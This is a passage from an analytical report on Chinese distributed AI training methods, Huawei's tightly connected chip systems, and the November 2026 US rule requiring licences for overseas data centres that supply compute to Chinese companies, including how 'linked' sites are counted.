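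These systems do not train models, but they could help training indirectly. A company that can serve users with older or scattered chips has more of its best chips free for training.

### Low-communication methods for pre-training

Some Chinese researchers have developed versions of DiLoCo for much slower lines, but their tests are less convincing than the trials over fast fibre. *Cross-region Model Training with Communication-Computation Overlapping and Delay Compensation* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoDC, a method meant to improve on Streaming DiLoCo, in which updates arrive several steps late. CoCoDC estimates how the shared model would have changed in the meantime and adjusts it by that amount. If a shared value of 1.00 arrives five steps late and the replica's own value has been falling by 0.002 per step, CoCoDC would start from about 0.99, before correcting for the difference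 between the replica and the shared model.

CoCoDC, developed by a team at the University of Science and Technology of China, reached a set level of accuracy in 10,292 steps, 21 per cent fewer than the 13,021 needed by Streaming DiLoCo. Ordinary DiLoCo needed 10,821. Part of the gain over Streaming DiLoCo may come from sending more data, because CoCoDC made eight exchanges in every 100 steps, compared with four. The team simulated four data centres with four A100s in a single server, so no data crossed a long-distance line, and the model had only 150 million parameters.

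Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, used a much larger model. They are from a subsidiary of China Mobile, another state-owned operator, and Zero Gravity Labs, the developer of 0G. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 107 billion parameters on 160 A800s, and used software to limit the connections to 1 gigabit per second. DiLoCoX combines several ways of reducing traffic:

- A pipeline divides the model between chips.
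- The replicas exchange updates every 125 steps. They compress each update about eightfold, which brings the total saving to about 1,000-fold.
- The replicas continue training during the exchange, so each update takes effect a whole round late.

DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as standard data parallelism over the same slow connections. But those connections had nearly halted standard data parallelism, which processed only 10.4 tokens per second. Training on a trillion tokens at DiLoCoX's rate would take more than eight years. Each chip performed about 15 trillion useful operations per second, or 5 per cent of its nominal speed, while large runs typically reach about 40 per cent.

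The model was also worse, with a loss of 4.20 after 4,000 steps, compared with 3.90 for standard training. That is a difference of nearly 8 per cent, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The largest gap in Google's tests of DiLoCo with up to eight replicas was 3.9 per cent, for the smallest model. Compression caused most of the gap in DiLoCoX, since the loss was 4.02 without it. The run was very short and used a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the gap might shrink in longer training. DiLoCoX is therefore evidence that the software can run a model of this size over a slow network, but not that the trained model will be good.

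| Test | Chips | Parameters | Connection between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, 500 km | 1,024 | 177 billion | 3,200 gigabits per second |
| GeoPipe | 64 Ascend 910Bs | 13 and 72 billion | Up to 3,200 gigabits per second |
| TensorHub, two sites | 24 Nvidia Hopper chips | 9 billion | 200 gigabits per second per machine |
| StreamRL, two sites | 32 H20s, plus H800s | 7 billion | 80 gigabits per second |
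| DiLoCoX | 160 A800s | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second, imposed by software |
| CoCoDC | 4 A100s | 0.15 billion | Simulated in one server |

The Chinese evidence for distributed training is strongest for fast private lines, which large companies can afford, and weakest for pre-training over the slow connections that would let many small owners pool their chips.

### Huawei's tightly connected systems

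Huawei has put most of its effort into tightly connecting many weaker chips at one site, rather than spreading training across several sites. A developer with weaker chips has to divide each layer of a model among more of them to reach the same speed. The chips then exchange more data, and slow links would waste much of their computing power. Huawei therefore tries to make up for its weaker chips with more and faster connections.

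Huawei's UB-Mesh design, whose traffic analysis appears in the first section, connects each chip directly to many of its neighbours instead of sending most traffic through central switches. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and a full system has up to 8,192.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, on sale since 2025, tightly connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in this way. Together they have roughly the computing power of 300 H100s, less than half that of Nvidia's current rack of 72 Rubin chips. The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can hold 8,192 chips, each about half as powerful as an H100. A full system has the computing power of about 4,000 H100s, or six to seven Rubin racks. Huawei can therefore build a larger tightly connected group than Nvidia's rack, but it needs far more chips, space and electricity for the same computing power.

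Other Chinese companies have followed with their own supernodes. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor showed one at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Sugon presented the Dawning 8000, which China Daily calls the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips. If Chinese companies can run clusters of that size at one site, they have less need to link several sites.

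A developer could also combine the two approaches. Each site would have one or more systems such as the Atlas 950, which have the fast links that a DiLoCo replica needs, and the sites would exchange updates over ordinary fibre.

### The national computing network

China's government is connecting data centres across the country, but mainly so that customers can use distant computing power. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. If this figure counts 16-bit operations, the capacity is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, which is between the low and high estimates in the previous section. More than 70 high-speed routes connect the main computing hubs with other regions.

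The network includes a national service platform that is linking the platforms of 31 provinces and regions. Its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. The government wants data centres in places such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, where wind and solar power are plentiful, to serve customers in the east. The Xinhua article *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* reported in October 2026 that the central authorities had again included the network in guidelines for economic development.

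A customer in Shanghai who rents chips in Inner Mongolia is doing distributed training only if the run also uses chips at another site. The network could make such training easier by providing fast lines and one system for booking chips at several sites. But the chips would still have different owners and be of many types, so a developer would have to make them work together.

The Future Network Test Facility, also known as CENI, is a separate research network that connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of fibre. Gizmodo reports that its director, Liu Yunjie, said it could let linked computing centres work at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single centre, and named training large AI models as one use.

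The published demonstration was a file transfer. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the network moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware gives the distance as 1,000 kilometres. The transfer speed works out to 100 gigabits per second, which is good for scientific data but only 1/32 the speed of China Telecom's line between Beijing and Tianjin.

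That speed would be far too slow to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 with standard data parallelism, though fast enough with DiLoCo. Other methods or faster lines may achieve Liu's 98 per cent, but the file transfer is not evidence for it.

### The chips behind leading Chinese models

The leading Chinese models whose hardware is best known were trained on tightly connected clusters. DeepSeek used a cluster of H800s for DeepSeek-V3, and so did Moonshot for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. Huawei trained its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips, also in 2025. These runs are all more than a year old, so they are only a partial guide to how the companies train now.

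DeepSeek and Moonshot had no reason to divide their training runs between sites, because a developer gains nothing from doing so if its run fits in one building. DeepSeek needed less than two months with one cluster. Chinese developers will have a stronger reason to join sites if they attempt runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, since few Chinese sites could complete one quickly. They could also avoid dividing a run by renting a large site in South-East Asia, where Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models already.

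Reports that Harithas cited suggest that some companies may have gone further than their publications show. A company that uses smuggled chips has good reason not to describe its sites. The public record is therefore better evidence of what Chinese engineers can do than of how often leading developers do it.

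## How the law counts computing power rented across several sites

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, more than a third of all the AI compute they use. Until November 2026, US law did little to stop them. A BIS rule now requires a licence when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, so the rule's effect on distributed training depends on what counts as linked.

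### How Chinese companies came to rent American chips

US export controls mostly apply to goods that cross a border or change hands. Suppose a Singaporean company bought 5,000 H100s, installed them in Malaysia and rented them to a developer in Shanghai. The rental needed no licence because the chips never entered China and the developer didn't own them. If the developer had bought the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the seller would have needed a licence, because the controls covered companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated.

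The gap goes back to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations do not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or a cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when a foreigner used a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code. Both opinions long predate the chip controls of 2022, which made access to a foreign data centre far more valuable.

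Chinese companies soon made use of the gap. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties. Larger deals followed, such as INF Tech's use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology was calling cloud access a "path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import the chips.

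The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, giving officials some control over the data centres that rent them out. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses the rental gap, on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The bill passed the House partly because many people thought BIS lacked this power.

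### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but BIS may change it after reading public comments. It uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following an executive order that adopted the term.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen others write a BIS rule. BIS must therefore interpret and enforce definitions that other officials drafted.

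The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or computers that contain them, if the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined total processing performance of the chips. "Chinese companies" here means companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong.

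In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A chip dealer therefore cannot defend itself by saying it never asked who the data centre's customers are.

Under the rule, BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the government could license some rentals abroad, just as it has licensed some sales of H200s to China itself.

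#### Chips outside the United States

Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. US law still covers them because it extends to foreign products made with certain American technology, and the new rule keeps this principle for AI chips worldwide. US law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply to the new licence requirement, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by building controlled chips into a foreign server.

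The licence requirement applies to the supply of chips, not to the rental service itself, so BIS can restrict many rentals without the powers that the Remote Access Security Act would give it. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule greatly narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not, on its face, completely overturn it. The rule is aimed at data centres overseas, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as concerning compute inside the United States.

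Controlling the supply works well for new chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse the licence before delivery. Chips already installed raise a harder legal question. If a data centre later starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS requires its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer to get a licence, even if that party had nothing to do with the original sale. A data centre could dispute that a new customer amounts to a transfer, because the chips may not have moved or changed owner. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

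#### Existing services and exemptions

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a data centre that plans to buy newer chips every year or two, but milder for an owner with no plans to expand. Some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

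The data-centre requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, which runs video apps and develops language models. The same chips can run both kinds of software, so a data centre that relies on the exemption needs a way to know what its customer is running.

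A separate requirement covers all advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

| | Data-centre requirement | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Data centres anywhere overseas | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
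| When a licence is needed | Chinese companies will get more than 12 million aggregate TPP | For any advanced AI chips |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier files regular reports |

A supplier therefore does not need a licence under the five-country requirement to send an American cloud company chips for a data centre in Malaysia. It would still need one under the data-centre requirement if it knew that Chinese companies would rent computing power above the threshold there.

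BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The possible responses it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for the country in the US export control system.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the threshold of 12 million equals 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) 16-bit operations per second (12 million / 16). At a typical efficiency of 40 per cent, chips at the threshold would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

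A data centre exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, since each has a TPP of 15,840. The H200 has the same TPP, and 758 of them would cost about $19 million at $25,000 each. Nvidia's current Rubin chips exceed the threshold with 86, little more than one rack of 72. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, each with about two and a half times the TPP of an H100, total more than seven times the threshold.

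The table shows how long 758 H100s would need for some of the training runs and legal thresholds mentioned in earlier sections.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| Reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 52 years |

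DeepSeek-V3 is close to the most that this amount of hardware could produce in a reasonable time. DeepSeek trained the model in 54 days on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, which had about 32 million aggregate TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. A frontier model is far out of reach. Grok 4, a 2025 model, would take 52 years to train on this amount of hardware. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so a frontier run at the end of 2026 would probably take much longer.

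The threshold is lower than it would need to be to restrict only frontier pre-training. But BIS also wants to restrict who can run advanced models, citing the dangers of cyber-espionage and weapons development. These uses take much less compute than training a frontier model. A few hundred H100s are enough to run a large existing model for many users at once, or to adapt one for a particular purpose.

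A low threshold also covers companies that pose little danger. Dean Ball's general objection to thresholds applies here, because chips keep getting faster while the threshold stays the same. In 2020, when the A100 was new, exceeding 12 million TPP would have taken about 2,400 of Nvidia's best chips, but a Chinese start-up can now do it by renting two racks.

### When several data centres count as one

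Compute at several sites counts towards one total if the sites are linked. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition, data centres count as linked if they share resources, spread work among themselves and keep copies of data "as a unified whole". The connections can be digital, so the sites don't have to be close together.

The new definition is a clear change from BIS's earlier approach. The agency's definition of a supercomputer, which still applies to other exports, covers only equipment within a fixed volume of space. The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 covered only clusters with fast links. Morrison Foerster's summary of the new definition mentions neither distance nor link speed. Distributed training methods now let developers train across sites hundreds of kilometres apart, sometimes over slow links, so a definition limited by distance or speed would miss much of the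 training they make possible.

How the definition applies depends on how a developer joins the sites. With standard data parallelism, the sites exchange data at every training step, often every few seconds, and none can continue for long without the others. It would be hard to deny that they work as a unified whole.

DiLoCo is a less obvious case, because each site may train alone for half an hour or more before it exchanges anything. It fits the data-copying part of the definition well, since every site holds the same weights after a synchronisation. Resource sharing is less clear, because each replica runs only on its own group of chips. The sites also may not balance workloads if each works through a fixed share of the text. A court or BIS would have to decide whether the definition requires all three features or only lists them as typical signs of a joint operation.

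The main argument for counting such sites as linked is based on the rule's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using significant amounts of American computing power to train advanced models. One developer directs the work, every site contributes to the same model, and the total compute determines how capable that model can become. How often the sites exchange data is a technical choice that has little to do with the danger, so on this argument it should not decide whether they count as linked.

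The argument against such a broad definition is that it would have no obvious limit. Almost all data centres are connected to the internet, and many exchange files. If an occasional transfer were enough to link two sites, a customer could link one data centre to another without the owner knowing. Companies facing penalties can reasonably expect a test they can apply to their own buildings. The law could instead count sites as linked whenever they contribute to the same training run, however often they exchange data, but owners would then need to know what their customers are training.

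Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because one site may generate answers while another trains the model, as in ByteDance's TensorHub system. The sites divide one job and copy the model's weights from one to the other, so this arrangement fits the definition's wording better than DiLoCo does, even though it needs only modest network links.

The definition may cover ordinary cloud services more clearly than it covers low-communication training. Cloud companies often connect several data centres in a region so that they can move customers' work if one site fails, and they keep copies of the data at more than one site. Suppose a company rents 100 H100s to Chinese customers at each of ten such data centres. The total is 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, and the company could need a licence even if no customer trains a model at more than one site.

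That example also assumes that officials add up the computing power of all the Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute for "an entity" with headquarters in China and in another to "companies". If officials count each customer separately, ten start-ups with 100 H100s each would each be well below the threshold. But if officials count them together, a data centre could cross the threshold by accepting one more small customer.

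Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. It advises companies with several data centres to assess whether BIS might treat them as one site. Cloud companies will probably want a narrow definition that they can check easily. Supporters of strict controls have reason to ask BIS to state that low-communication training counts.

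Rahman found in May 2026 that splitting hardware can undermine size thresholds, but the cost rises steeply with scale. The meaning of "linked" therefore probably matters more for models the size of DeepSeek-V3 than for frontier models, which would need dozens or hundreds of times the threshold amount of compute.

### Customer checks and information-sharing

A licence requirement works only if suppliers find out who will use the chips. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including tracing direct and indirect ownership by companies in China. Suppliers need to trace ownership because a customer registered in Singapore may have a parent company in Shenzhen.

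Companies had reason to expect such checks before the rule. When the House passed its bill in January, Wise (2026) predicted in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that cloud companies would have to verify customers more thoroughly and keep records of individual transactions. The separate January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already imposed similar duties on Chinese buyers.

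With these checks, a data centre can learn who its customer is, but not what the customer rents elsewhere. A company that owns all the sites can add up the customer's compute from its own records. If different companies own the sites, each company sees only its own share, the problem Kryś and colleagues raised about reporting thresholds.

BIS could decide that two data centres with different owners are linked but still be unable to show that either owner knew about the other. The knowledge requirement protects a company that has made honest enquiries, so a broad definition of "linked" would have little effect on computing power rented from separate companies unless someone combined those companies' information.

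Heim and Pilz suggested that cloud companies could share such information with each other. That would be difficult because customer lists are commercially sensitive, and companies that exchange details about sales and capacity can break competition law. A government office could collect the reports instead. American banks already report suspicious transactions this way to a Treasury bureau, which can compare reports from many banks without showing one bank's customers to another.

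An office of this kind could add up all the compute that each Chinese company and its subsidiaries rent, whether or not the sites are connected. The legal meaning of "linked" would then matter much less, since the total would be the same for one site, ten joined sites or ten separate ones. But this count would treat a company that serves users in ten countries the same as one that trains a single large model. Officials could use the licence application to tell them apart.

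The new rule achieves only a small part of this. Under the exemption for American companies in the five countries, chip suppliers must report regularly (monthly, according to Stan). These reports can show BIS where chips went, but BIS needs information from data centres to track who uses them afterwards. Licence applications will provide some of this information for rentals that companies declare. For the rest, BIS depends on data centres to cooperate in countries where it has no power to inspect records by itself.

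Singapore, Malaysia and the other host countries could help with that, but they gain investment and jobs from data centres with Chinese customers. The threat of import restrictions and a lower export status gives their governments a reason to cooperate, though it could also encourage them to look for suppliers outside the United States.

### Early effects and China's response

Some companies reacted to the rule within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may go ahead if BIS grants licences, so this figure does not yet measure lost computing power.

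SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run more of their finished models abroad. The rule covers running models as well as training them, so it would also affect a Chinese company that serves users from a large rented site. But a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for its own customers is probably using the compute for itself, so Chinese developers could still reach users abroad this way.

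Moving training to China would make distributed training more important to Chinese developers. If they lost all the compute they rent abroad, their total by ChinaTalk's count would fall from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, and the remaining chips would be spread over many sites. Joining those sites would not replace the lost million, and some of the remaining chips would have to take over the rented chips' work.

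Reuters reported in November 2026 on expected delays at two leading Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Access to chips is only one of the pressures on these companies, as American developers have also taken measures against distillation from their models. The delays alone therefore don't show how well the rental rule works.

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or wait longer for each run to finish, and may have to limit how many users it serves. A developer that can no longer use a stronger model's answers for training, a method called distillation, can still use all its chips but has to get good training material in some other way, such as by paying experts or using more reinforcement learning. The extra reinforcement learning takes more compute, so a shortage of chips makes the loss of distillation harder to overcome.

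Any delay reported in November is also hard to attribute to the rule, because existing rental services had until 17 February 2027 to get a licence and most could still have been running. The rule could already have affected plans for new data centres, and suppliers may have become cautious before it took effect. Better evidence would come after February, from comparing developers that rented heavily abroad with those that trained mainly on chips in China. If only the developers that rented abroad slowed down, the rule would be the likelier cause. Distributed training can help with a shortage of chips in one place, but it cannot restore access to a stronger model.

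China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access. Beijing had been limiting H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, but Chinese companies had been able to rent American hardware abroad without weakening that policy at home. The dispute puts host countries under pressure from both governments, because Washington threatens penalties if they tolerate evasion and Beijing opposes the rule they are expected to help enforce.
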